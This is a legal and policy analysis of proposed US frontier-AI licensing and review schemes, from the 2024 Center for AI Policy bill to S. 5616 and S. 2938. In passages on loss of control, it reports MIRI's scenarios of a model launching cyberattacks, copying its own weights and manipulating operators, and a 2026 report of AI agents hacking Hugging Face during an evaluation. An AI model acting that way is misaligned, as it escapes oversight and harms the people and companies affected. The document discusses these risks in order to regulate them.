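The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. Officials could then suspend permits, demand precautions, restrict access to hardware and stop work on frontier systems. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), an opinion piece in The Federalist, quotes clauses that allow the government to "seize, sequester, or encrypt model weights", to keep named people away from a system, and to order a general moratorium on frontier AI. A final clause allows any other action consistent with the act that the Administrator considers necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk.

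The Administrator could also use some emergency powers without the President's approval. Chilson wrote that the Administrator alone could shut down the frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved. Green-Lowe is more likely to be right about the time limit because his organization drafted the bill, but two months is still a long shutdown for one official to impose alone.

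Mowshowitz defended the emergency section by asking what critics would want a President to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat. He argued that the government already has this power in practice and that writing it down is better. This is a good argument for having some emergency power, but it does not show that the power should last a year or extend to every developer when one system is the danger.

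### Open weights

A model with published weights fails five of the eight deployment criteria, by Mowshowitz's count. Its developer cannot trace who uses it, keep it out of particular countries, prevent modifications or shut it down. Evidence that the model is robustly aligned also loses much of its value, because users can train the alignment away.

The bill does not ban open release. It directs the agency to weigh the difficulty of removing a dangerous open model from the market against the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". It also forbids automatic decisions, so the panel must apply all the criteria to each open model. Mowshowitz thought this evaded the problem. In his view, no high-concern model could pass any reasonable set of criteria with its weights published, though a developer might still be able to release its source code or training data.

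He is right if the agency treats control after release as essential. If it adds up scores instead, a very low danger rating might outweigh the five failures. That could happen if a model is high-concern only because it is near the frontier, and testing finds no dangerous ability. The drafters may have written the clause with such models in mind, but they left the agency to decide how much each criterion counts.

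Chilson complained that open-source projects would have to verify and track every user and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, pointing out that open projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the rules fairly. Neither point answers the complaint, because a project exempt from fees could still have to identify its users. The criteria for weights include knowing customers' real identities. This criterion is scored, so it is weaker than the flat requirement Chilson described, but a project that could not meet it would start at a disadvantage.

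### The 2025 redraft

The Center for AI Policy, which has since run out of funding, published a successor called the Responsible AI Act in April 2025. According to the Center's announcement, the act exempts developers of narrow systems and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. This exempts nearly everyone outside the largest companies. At 2023 prices, $1 billion would have bought roughly 10^27 FLOP of training, a thousand times the amount that makes a system medium-concern under the 2024 bill.

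An independent auditor would have to confirm that a developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Data centers would have to meet minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks. The act would also set a standard of care for lawsuits and provide emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties.

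The concern levels appear to have been dropped, since the announcement does not mention them and describes only one class of covered developer and one kind of permit, for deployment. As described, the act would require a license for developers above a spending threshold. Licensing would be graduated only if the agency used its power to demand further safeguards to set stricter conditions for more dangerous models.

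The redraft addresses two of the complaints about the 2024 bill, since few companies would need a permit and outside experts would do much of the technical work. Congress would still have found it a large step. The Center for AI Policy, in its *Model Legislation* (2025), described the act as "relatively ambitious" by the standards of that year's debate and as something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. It invited congressional offices to use any part they liked.

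### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a "three-tiered" scheme whose licenses are divided by activity rather than by level of danger. To get a training license, required above 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to present plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down. A data center or cloud provider above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute license and would have to track its hardware and check its customers. A developer building a product on a licensed model would need to declare the product's purpose and sector to get an application license.

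A company that owns its data center, trains a large model there and builds an app on it would need all three. If it then trained a far more dangerous model, it would need the same three again. The regulator could demand more of the second model, but the brief has no separate tier for it.

The compute threshold is very low. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second, so around 100 would reach the threshold, and many universities have that many. Such a cluster would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only on clusters a thousand times larger. Requiring licenses at ControlAI's threshold would make it harder to train a big model across many small sites, but it would also cover a great many data centers too small to train one alone.

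The application license would be less strict than the 2024 bill about changes to a product. A product substantially similar to one already licensed, with no significant gain in capability, would get automatic approval, so a developer would not have to apply again after a minor change such as adding a button. The product might still need permission from its sector's regulator.

ControlAI would also ban AI systems, even those below the thresholds, from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks or improving other AI systems, and would let the regulator forbid them to access outside networks. The ban on AI improving AI could cover an ordinary coding assistant if an engineer used it to write training software. The brief would need substantial redrafting to serve as statutory text. One clause bars development unless a robust safety case "cannot be made", which is the reverse of what ControlAI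 must have meant.

### Favoritism and capture

If officials can judge a company's reputation and willingness, they can favor companies they like. Mowshowitz supports much of the bill, but he read the scoring factors to mean that following the rules alone would not entitle a company to a permit. He thought the factors could lead officials to deny Elon Musk a permit or shut out newcomers.

Newcomers would be at a disadvantage even if the panel were honest. If two companies submitted models with the same abilities and security, but only one had a five-year record of accurate forecasts, that company would score higher under the bill. The criterion is not arbitrary, because past conduct is evidence about future conduct, but a company cannot build a record in frontier AI if nobody will license its first frontier model.

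Mowshowitz replied that strict technical rules also have a drawback. A company that wants to evade them can look for gaps, so rules that give officials no room for judgment must be tighter for everyone. He did not think the bill had found the right balance, and he did not claim to have found it himself.

The bill has some safeguards against favoritism. Random selection makes it hard for a company to get a friendly panel. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules constrain the companies more than they constrain the Administrator, who appoints the judges and writes the scoring rules. An Administrator who wanted to punish a company could write scoring rules that disadvantage it, without speaking to a panel.

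How an agency is funded can also distort its judgment. According to Chilson, fees and fines would fund the 2024 agency, which would give it a reason to impose more of them. ControlAI proposes charging regulated companies fees, which it compares to those of the Food and Drug Administration. An agency has a reason to keep applicants coming if it depends on their fees, and to find violations if it keeps the fines. Congress could avoid both incentives by paying for the agency from general funds and sending fines to the Treasury.

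Rejecting licensing would leave official discretion in place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A company blocked this way has no published standard to meet and no panel to appeal to, so it would be better off under even the 2024 bill. That does not excuse vague criteria in a statute, though, because Congress could write clearer ones.

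### Expertise and delay

The agency would need people who understand frontier models, and AI companies pay such people very well. The bill would let the agency hire faster and pay 150% of base pay in many posts. It would also bar from senior posts anyone who worked at a frontier laboratory in the past three years. This would reduce regulatory capture but exclude many of the people with the most current knowledge.

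Mowshowitz asked someone with experience in politics to read the bill. The reader thought it was professionally drafted but considered creating a new agency a serious mistake, because an existing one could start work and enforce the rules sooner. Mowshowitz saw a case for a new agency with its own culture. ControlAI would build on the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up inside the Commerce Department in 2023, and make it independent.

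The 2025 redraft relies on private auditors instead. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favor such audits partly because they don't depend entirely on the government's expertise. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level. An auditor who certified today that a developer's safeguards would prevent catastrophe would therefore be relying partly on the developer's honesty.

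Auditors can be captured too, particularly if the company chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a supervisor for the auditors. Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditing. Brundage and colleagues do acknowledge its limits, warning that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A permit based on an audit would therefore need a way to expire.

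*Regulatory Markets* (2026) proposes a middle course between governments that lack technical knowledge and private bodies that are not under democratic control. It builds on a model from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in which the government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, and companies choose among those regulators. The government would still need some of the same scarce experts to check whether the regulators were meeting its goals.

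A shortage of staff would also delay applicants. Congress could treat an application as approved if the agency missed its deadline. That would protect companies, but an overworked agency would approve models without reviewing them. Automatic approval for minor changes, as in ControlAI's scheme, is less risky and leaves staff more time for other applications.

### Is a permit a restraint on speech?

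Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. A prior restraint forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts presume that most prior restraints violate the First Amendment. The objection succeeds only if the permit restricts speech and lacks the safeguards that courts accept in other licensing schemes.

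The hardware permit doesn't restrict speech, because owning chips doesn't express an idea. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in a form that other people can read and discuss. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody debates one by one.

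Mark and Scher's main precedent is *Bernstein*, in which a researcher challenged the requirement that he get a license to publish encryption software. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his source code was protected speech. The panel did not decide whether object code, the version that a computer runs, was also protected. Mark and Scher, who compare model weights to object code, overstate the ruling when they read it as denying object code protection. The court also withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding.

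Later rulings help the government more. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government lawyer would make the same argument for restricting weights that help people make pathogens. The developer would answer that a language model's only function is to produce language, so regulating what it does means regulating what it expresses.

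The First Amendment argument is strongest against the deployment permit. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give a model speech rights, but they think the First Amendment likely protects text that people use a model to produce. It also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. If the agency refused a deployment permit, millions of potential users could argue that it had taken away a writing tool and a source of reading material.

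Even so, a license that affects speech can be lawful. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order not to publish, from an administrative one, in which an agency reviews applications under set procedures. To justify a classic restraint, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval of AI models as an administrative restraint and probably to allow it.

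In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide within a short, fixed time and then either license the film or go to court and prove its case. The 2024 bill sets a 60-day limit, but an agency that lacks the capacity to meet it may exceed it, and the company must appeal and sue. Anthropic's later draft is closer to *Freedman* because the government would need a federal judge to block a release.

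Courts are less demanding if a permit has nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large events in parks, even though it lacked *Freedman*'s procedures, because the rule had clear standards and courts could review refusals. It is hard to say whether a deployment permit is neutral in this sense, because testing whether a model can break into a computer network looks like a test of function, while testing whether it will explain how a virus spreads is closer to a judgment about content.

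A statute would be harder to abuse politically if it tied refusals to a model's measured abilities, set a deadline that the agency could not extend, and made the agency defend refusals in court. Scoring an applicant's reputation would increase the risk, because an official could use the score to punish a company for its politics. Requiring users to have a "pro-social" interest would also increase it.

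### Delegating open-ended powers

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and two doctrines limit how much of it an agency can exercise. Congress can satisfy one by explicitly stating the authority it is giving the agency, while the other depends on the limits Congress sets on that authority.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not assume that Congress gave an agency power over a matter of great economic or political importance unless the statute clearly says so. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to greenhouse gas rules in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Mark and Scher conclude that AI approval regulation needs a new act of Congress. The 2024 bill would largely satisfy the doctrine, since it creates the permits by name and states that Congress intends to delegate the power. Its instruction that courts interpret the whole act "broadly" is less useful, because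 an agency that relied on it to regulate something the bill never mentions would face the same objection.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected a challenge to the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. The goal of reducing "major security risks" would probably meet this requirement for the permits as a whole.

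The extremely-high-concern level is harder to defend because the agency would write both its definition and the conditions for deployment, and a company that knowingly broke those conditions could face a felony charge. A provisional definition in the statute or a list of the dangers that count would make the level easier to defend. The catch-all emergency clause has the same weakness, but it requires an imminent risk, which gives a court a standard to apply.

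The bill also lets new rules take effect sooner. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress normally has 60 days to examine a major rule before it takes effect. The text that Mowshowitz quotes waives this wait only if the Administrator finds that delay would endanger security, and Congress could still strike the rule down. Chilson described the bill more broadly, writing that it tries to exempt the Administrator from the Act. The President can already waive the wait in an emergency, so the main change is that the head of an agency could do it.

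### Court review after Loper Bright

In June 2024, two months after the Center published its bill, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to the agency's view.

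The decision matters most for the words the bill leaves vague. If the agency told our company that a new button was a "feature", or that a change in its users was "substantial", a judge would no longer defer to that reading merely because it was reasonable. This would give the company some protection against an overreaching agency. But neither side would know the answer until a court ruled, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree.

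Compute thresholds are safer from legal challenge because the bill gives the agency discretion over technical definitions. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can expressly grant such discretion, in which case judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A court would therefore have little reason to choose its own FLOP figure. The decision also leaves in place the ordinary standards for reviewing findings of fact. If a panel found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a company challenging the finding would have to show that it lacked adequate support.

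The drafters tried to limit the courts more directly, by requiring "clear and convincing evidence" before a judge could weaken a stricter rule. Congress has wide power to set standards of review, and *Loper Bright* rested largely on a statute that Congress can amend. But the requirement also covers claims that the Administrator exceeded the agency's authority. Those claims raise questions of law, which courts do not usually decide by weighing evidence, so judges might well ignore the requirement when ruling on them.

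The bill's severability clause, which covers what happens if part of the act is unconstitutional, directs courts to amend the faulty part so as to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Federal courts would probably decline, because they have generally refused to rewrite statutes, which they regard as the job of Congress. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, objected to the clause, while Mowshowitz thought it good law if courts can legally follow it. A fallback rule in the bill itself, such as a fixed compute threshold that applies if a court strikes down the agency's, would not require courts to rewrite the law.

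Companies could also claim a right to fair procedure before the agency takes something from them. Mark and Scher consider the risk small but advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If a statute required the agency to issue a permit to every applicant that met fixed standards, a qualified applicant would have a strong claim to a hearing before a refusal. Leaving the decision to the agency's discretion weakens that claim, but the same discretion makes the permit vulnerable under the First Amendment. The hearing is the easier of the two problems for Congress to solve, because the 2024 bill already provides a panel and an appeal.

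## Licenses graded by how widely a model may be released

The Center for AI Policy's model bill, released in April 2024, would let a panel attach conditions to a deployment permit, including limits on who may use the model. That same month, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a licensing framework centered on how widely a model could be released. Under it, the government could still license a riskier model, but for fewer users.

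### The April 2024 framework

The two-page framework covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the compute figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order and wanted the figure reviewed regularly. They described these models as "yet to be developed".

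The proposal covers only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. In a letter to Senate leaders, which Senator Angus King's office published, the four senators conceded that a determined person, especially an expert, could already find much of the dangerous information online. They worried more about a single tool that would gather it for non-experts who asked simple questions.

Oversight would begin with companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI, which would report big transactions and vet their customers. A developer would notify the overseer when it was developing a frontier model and again before training runs. The framework includes no explicit power for the overseer to stop a run. Before release, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license.

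The tiers apply to that license. A low-risk model could get a license for open-source release, while a riskier one could get a license for "vetted customers or limited public use". The senators offered these as examples and did not say how many tiers there would be, what result would separate them, or who would count as vetted. They also did not say what would happen to a model too dangerous even for vetted customers, though presumably the overseer could refuse to license it.

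The evaluation would consider only whether a model had "sufficient safeguards" against the four dangers. Whether safeguards are sufficient depends on who can access the model. Identity checks and filters may be enough if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but they do nothing once anyone can download it.

The senators did not choose an overseer. They listed four options:

- A new interagency body could follow the model of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks.
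- The Commerce Department could use its standards institute, NIST, and its export-control bureau.
- The Energy Department has supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with classified information. The last of these matters because a tester needs to know nuclear secrets to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct.
- Congress could create a new agency, on the grounds that the risks do not fit within any existing one.

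Whichever option Congress chose, the staff would include AI scientists and engineers as well as weapons and security specialists, some of them on loan from other agencies.

The AGORA database's copy of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) wrongly labels the framework "enacted" as of April 16, 2024, the day the senators announced it. Congress never voted on the framework, and the senators described it in their letter as "an attempt to start a dialogue".

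### How the license became a veto

Senator Maggie Hassan joined the four senators in December to introduce a follow-up bill, S. 5616, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds radiological threats to the list of dangers. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by an Under Secretary, inside the Commerce Department. Eight named agencies would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more, so the bill combines the Commerce option with some of the interagency one.

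Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary would design an evaluation and write standardized rubrics for judging the results. Senator Hassan's office called the evaluation a "take-home test" because the developer would run it itself. The developer would then submit its findings with a written notice, and the Under Secretary could open a review or do nothing.

A review would have to end within 90 days of the Under Secretary accepting the notice. Reviewers would apply the rubrics to the developer's results and decide whether it had done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs. They would also check whether the developer was complying with the rest of the act and could demand more material. If the Under Secretary found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the office could prohibit deployment, provided it told the developer within five days of finishing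 the review. It would also have to explain the decision. The bill does not say whether a review that ran past 90 days could still support a prohibition.

A developer that received a prohibition could ask for a second review, which the Under Secretary would have to complete within another 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide. If officials used all the time available and the developer responded immediately at each step, the first prohibition would come on day 95, the second on day 190 and the Secretary's decision on day 280. The bill does not provide for an appeal to the courts, though other federal law lets companies challenge most final agency decisions.

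This process does not produce a license. If the Under Secretary never opens a review, or opens one and finds no problem, the developer needs no permission. The bill also provides no middle outcome, such as an order limiting the model to vetted customers.

| | April 2024 framework | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice |
| Before release | Evaluation and license | Evaluation and notice |
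| If officials do nothing | Developer may not release | Developer may release |
| Possible decisions | License for a wide or narrow audience; presumably refusal | Prohibition or no prohibition |
| Changing the compute threshold | Regular re-evaluation | Secretary recommends; Congress must amend the act |

An Under Secretary might still reintroduce some grading informally. After a prohibition, a developer that had planned to publish its weights could return with a plan for hosted access and stronger safeguards, which the Under Secretary might clear on a second review. CFIUS, which the sponsors cited as a comparison, often settles cases by negotiating conditions. But CFIUS has legal authority to enforce its agreements, and S. 5616 gives the new office no equivalent. If the developer later published the weights anyway, the government's best argument would be that publication was a new deployment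 and required a new notice. That argument is a good one because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes open-source release, but the bill does not explicitly settle the point.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Any other violation of the act would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the act. A developer that skipped the evaluation and sent no notice would face a fine but no prison term, because the crime is deploying a model that has already been prohibited. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford the fine, and a court order to stop selling the model would deter it more.

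The bill would also require developers to meet cybersecurity standards that protect their model weights, and to follow government standards for red-teaming (structured attempts to make a model misbehave) and for reducing the five listed risks during training.

In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe said that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". That understates the burden on developers, who would have to meet the cybersecurity and red-teaming standards, report on them, and run the evaluation, though they would not have to wait for a license. How much the bill would improve security depends on whether a small office spots the dangerous model among the notices and acts in time.

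### Dangerous compared with what?

The evaluation would have to measure whether a model raises risk above a baseline. The bill defines the baseline as a person's ability to create one of the five kinds of threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model".

How much a model helps depends heavily on who that person is. An experienced virologist may gain little from a model that would greatly increase what a beginner could do. The bill lets the Under Secretary choose whom to test, though the senators' concern about non-experts suggests testing beginners.

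The baseline excludes only covered models, so the imagined person may use a search engine and any model trained with 10^26 operations or less. As these smaller models improve, the baseline rises, and the same frontier model appears to add less danger. This makes sense if the purpose is to measure what one more release would change. But a series of releases just under the compute threshold could raise the baseline so far that few models over the threshold would look dangerous.

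The test resembles an idea called marginal risk but uses a different baseline. Public Knowledge (2024), an advocacy group, wanted regulators to judge open models by the risk they add compared with closed models and existing technology. By that standard, a second dangerous model adds very little risk if an equally capable one is already available. Under S. 5616, the second model would score as badly as the first, because the baseline leaves out every covered model, including those already on the market. Developers could not justify a dangerous release by pointing to an earlier one, but the office might block an American product whose abilities anyone could download elsewhere.

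### Three models

Suppose the office gives 100 people with no training in biology a written test on handling a dangerous virus. The baseline is the ten who pass using search engines and small models. The office then repeats the test with three frontier models, first with their safeguards removed and then with them in place. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Pass without safeguards | Pass with safeguards | Under the framework | Under S. 5616 |
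|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | License for open-source release | Probably no review; any kind of release is lawful |
| B | 30 | 13 | License for limited public use | Hosted release probably goes ahead; prohibition likely if the developer plans to publish the weights |
| C | 70 | 40 | License for vetted customers, or refusal | Prohibition likely |

The bill handles Model A better because the developer files a notice and can release the model unless someone objects. Under the framework, the developer must wait for a license that it will almost certainly get.

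Model B's safeguards work well as long as the developer controls the servers. The framework lets the overseer allow hosted access but withhold permission to publish the weights. Under the bill, a reviewer would allow the model based on the 13 but prohibit it based on the 30. The rubrics would have to specify which figure matters for which kind of release. If the Under Secretary doesn't open a review, the developer can publish the weights without anyone having weighed the difference.

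Model C might be valuable to a few vaccine laboratories with good security, and the framework could license it for them alone. A prohibition under the bill would deny them access too, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving anyone access outside the developer's custody and makes no exception for researchers.

The framework therefore makes better use of the test results, but it needs much better tests because an overseer who divides models into three or four classes has to defend several cutoffs. The difference between 13 and 18 passes in a group of 100 could easily be chance. An official with only a veto can reserve it for cases like Model C without safeguards, where the result is hard to dispute.

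### Open weights and one-way decisions

With graded licenses, a regulator could first approve a model for 50 vetted customers, watch how they use it for six months, and then approve it for public release. If a hosted model turned out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, the regulator could move it back to the narrower tier, and the developer would close some accounts.

A regulator can't do this after publication. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone can copy published weights indefinitely and remove their safeguards at little cost. Users who adapt a model can also weaken its safety training by accident, and standard tests often miss the damage. License conditions don't help much either. The paper cites reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms forbade.

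The open tier therefore needs a stricter test than the others. A test of a hosted model covers what users can do with it today, behind the current safeguards. Once a model's weights are published, anyone can train it further and combine it with better tools, so the test has to cover what people could make it do in the coming years. In its response to the framework, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, advised evaluators to treat a model as having no safety training if its developer meant to publish the weights.

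S. 5616 makes the problem worse. Because it has no express waiting period, a developer could arguably publish its weights on the day it filed its notice and receive a prohibition 95 days later. By then thousands of people might have copies. Websites that hosted those copies, and people who passed them on, would not be breaking the act, because only a developer can "deploy" a model as the bill defines the word. But "developer" includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, or trains it further for a particular use. A ten-person company that adapted a published model would therefore have to meet the cybersecurity standards, and to run the government's evaluation before offering its version to customers.

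Even a hosted model would be hard to restrict later. The 90 days run from the original notice, and the bill provides no clear way to open a review if researchers discover a new danger a year after release.

Some critics reject the distinction between open and closed models. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), filed with a Commerce Department agency, argued that the distinction is a convenient description and shouldn't trigger different duties. It cited decades of experience with open-source software, which has not proved inherently riskier than closed software. The comparison is limited, though, because users of open-source software want the fixes that maintainers publish for its flaws, while a person who wants a model's help with a pathogen has no reason to install an update that removes that help.

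Restricting publication has costs. Public Knowledge credits open models with unique benefits for innovation, competition and inclusion. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model, but they still favor tiers, with publication only when there is credible evidence that the developer can control the risks. In a separate comment on open weights, MIRI (2024) also wanted confidence about safety before publication, though it thought the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. The framework reserved a tier for open release, so it would have been compatible with both views.

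How much a narrow license achieves also depends on what other developers publish. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable model a year later, an American license limited to vetted customers would by itself only delay the danger by a year. The government could use that year to improve screening of DNA orders or to patch important software. S. 5616 covers any large model accessible to American users, including foreign ones, but the US government can't retrieve weights from a server abroad by issuing an order.

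### Dangers that do not depend on the audience

MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" but thought it dealt with only half the problem. The four listed dangers all involve people misusing a model. MIRI was also concerned about loss of control, in which a model causes harm that its users and developers did not intend. Its examples included a model that launches a cyberattack to obtain more resources, copies its own weights to another computer, or manipulates the people operating it.

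Limiting a model's audience reduces the number of people who might misuse it, but does much less to prevent harm from a model that misbehaves on its own, which could happen with one customer or none. MIRI pointed out that this harm could occur during training or internal testing, before the developer had applied for a release license. It wanted evaluations for this risk from training onward, security measures designed to contain the model as well as prevent theft, and external audits.

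The senators adopted little of this in S. 5616. Developers would still test their own models. The bill forbids the Under Secretary to require tests for anything except the five listed risks, so an official worried about loss of control would have to go back to Congress. MIRI had also asked for a regulator that could update the compute threshold quickly, because by its figures the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, falling to about an eighth in two years. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would instead send Congress recommendations at least every two years.

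The bill could exclude unreleased models, because a covered model must be "accessible to users in the United States" and one that its developer hasn't released arguably isn't. A court would probably reject that reading for a model awaiting release, since it would make the evaluation before deployment pointless. The argument for exclusion is stronger for a model that a company intends to use only internally.

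An incident in 2026 strengthened MIRI's point about timing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, that summer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in August that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The senators list hacking among the dangers, but a license or review for release would not have governed how OpenAI ran that evaluation.

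The senators had a practical reason to keep the list short. Testers can compare what a beginner does with and without a model, as in the example above. MIRI acknowledged that testing for loss of control is much harder, because the test must reveal everything a model can do, and nobody yet knew how to tell when it had. This is a good reason to leave loss of control out of a pass-or-fail exam in 2024, but it doesn't explain why the bill should forbid the office to add such a test once somebody develops one.

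### No reintroduction

ARI president Brad Carson called S. 5616 a "launchpad for action next Congress" in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The American Institute of Physics's record of the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists only one action, its introduction on December 19, 2024.

No one appears to have reintroduced the bill after that. Romney left the Senate in January 2025. WLRN's September 2026 survey of AI legislation includes a "revived" safety bill from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, none of whom sponsored S. 5616. The terms of their draft reported in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) do not include a license graded by audience.

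## Government testing before release, with power to block

When Senator Romney's group turned its framework into a bill, it replaced the proposed license with a power to block a model's release. The license that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2023 later became a requirement to let the government test a model. By the time Senate negotiators tried to combine testing with a power to block in 2026, the executive branch had already restricted models from two companies without any new law.

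### One license, two ways in

AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) dates the Blumenthal–Hawley framework to September 7, 2023. The text, from Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body and hold a license if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition.

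These are two routes to the same license. The framework has no tiers, so the terms do not get stricter as a model gets more dangerous. A start-up selling face-matching software to police departments would have to meet the same listed conditions as OpenAI, even though its software might cause wrongful arrests and OpenAI's might help someone build a weapon.

To get the license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. These conditions govern how the company operates and don't set a result that the model must achieve. A company could therefore meet the testing condition even if its tests showed that its model could help a beginner make nerve gas. The oversight body might still refuse the license on the grounds that selling such a model is bad risk management,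 but the framework does not list a model's danger as a reason for refusal.

The body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, this wording would end the audit power once a company had its license. The senators almost certainly did not intend that, because the license conditions concern programs that the company must keep running. The body would also cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general, and report on AI's economic effects. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

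The framework leaves open what makes a model "sophisticated" or a situation high-risk, and whether the license covers training, release or both. Licensing based on high-risk use has a further problem, because a developer does not always choose how people use its model. For example, if a company publishes a general image model and a police department adapts it to recognize faces, one reading of the framework would require the company to get a license.

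CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, responded that the government would need to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license firms properly. It offered its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalog of harms that AI systems have caused, as a starting point. The catalog would help more with facial recognition, which has a record of mistakes to study, than with GPT-4's successors, because the main reason to license those is to prevent harms that have not happened yet.

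The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) supported enacting the framework. Its criticisms were suggestions for the bill text: specific criteria for deciding which systems need a license, thresholds that adapt as algorithms improve, and a fast track for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk.

The Center for AI Policy also proposed a larger change, to what the licensing body would examine. It wanted the body to review the model's technical safeguards and their limits, the developer's protection against theft, and the model's dangerous abilities, including writing malware, designing bioweapons, copying itself and deceiving people. Under those rules, the nerve gas result would count against the application. Six months later the Center put much of this into its own model bill.

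### The 2025 act drops the license

On September 29, 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, rather than turning the framework into a licensing bill. The act would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment and close it after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley said the bill would keep Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Blumenthal said AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe".

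The act covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so facial recognition companies would have no duties unless their systems exceeded that threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary bill, the resolution would need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The threshold would therefore probably become outdated, as any fixed compute threshold does.

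The text published by the U.S. Congress defines covered developers broadly. The term includes anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in commerce, and it applies as soon as a company takes steps to start a training run. The department could therefore demand information about a model long before its release, but it could not stop the training.

A covered developer would have to participate in the program and provide, on request, the materials needed to carry it out. These could include:

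- the system's code
- its training data
- its weights
- the interface or other software that runs it
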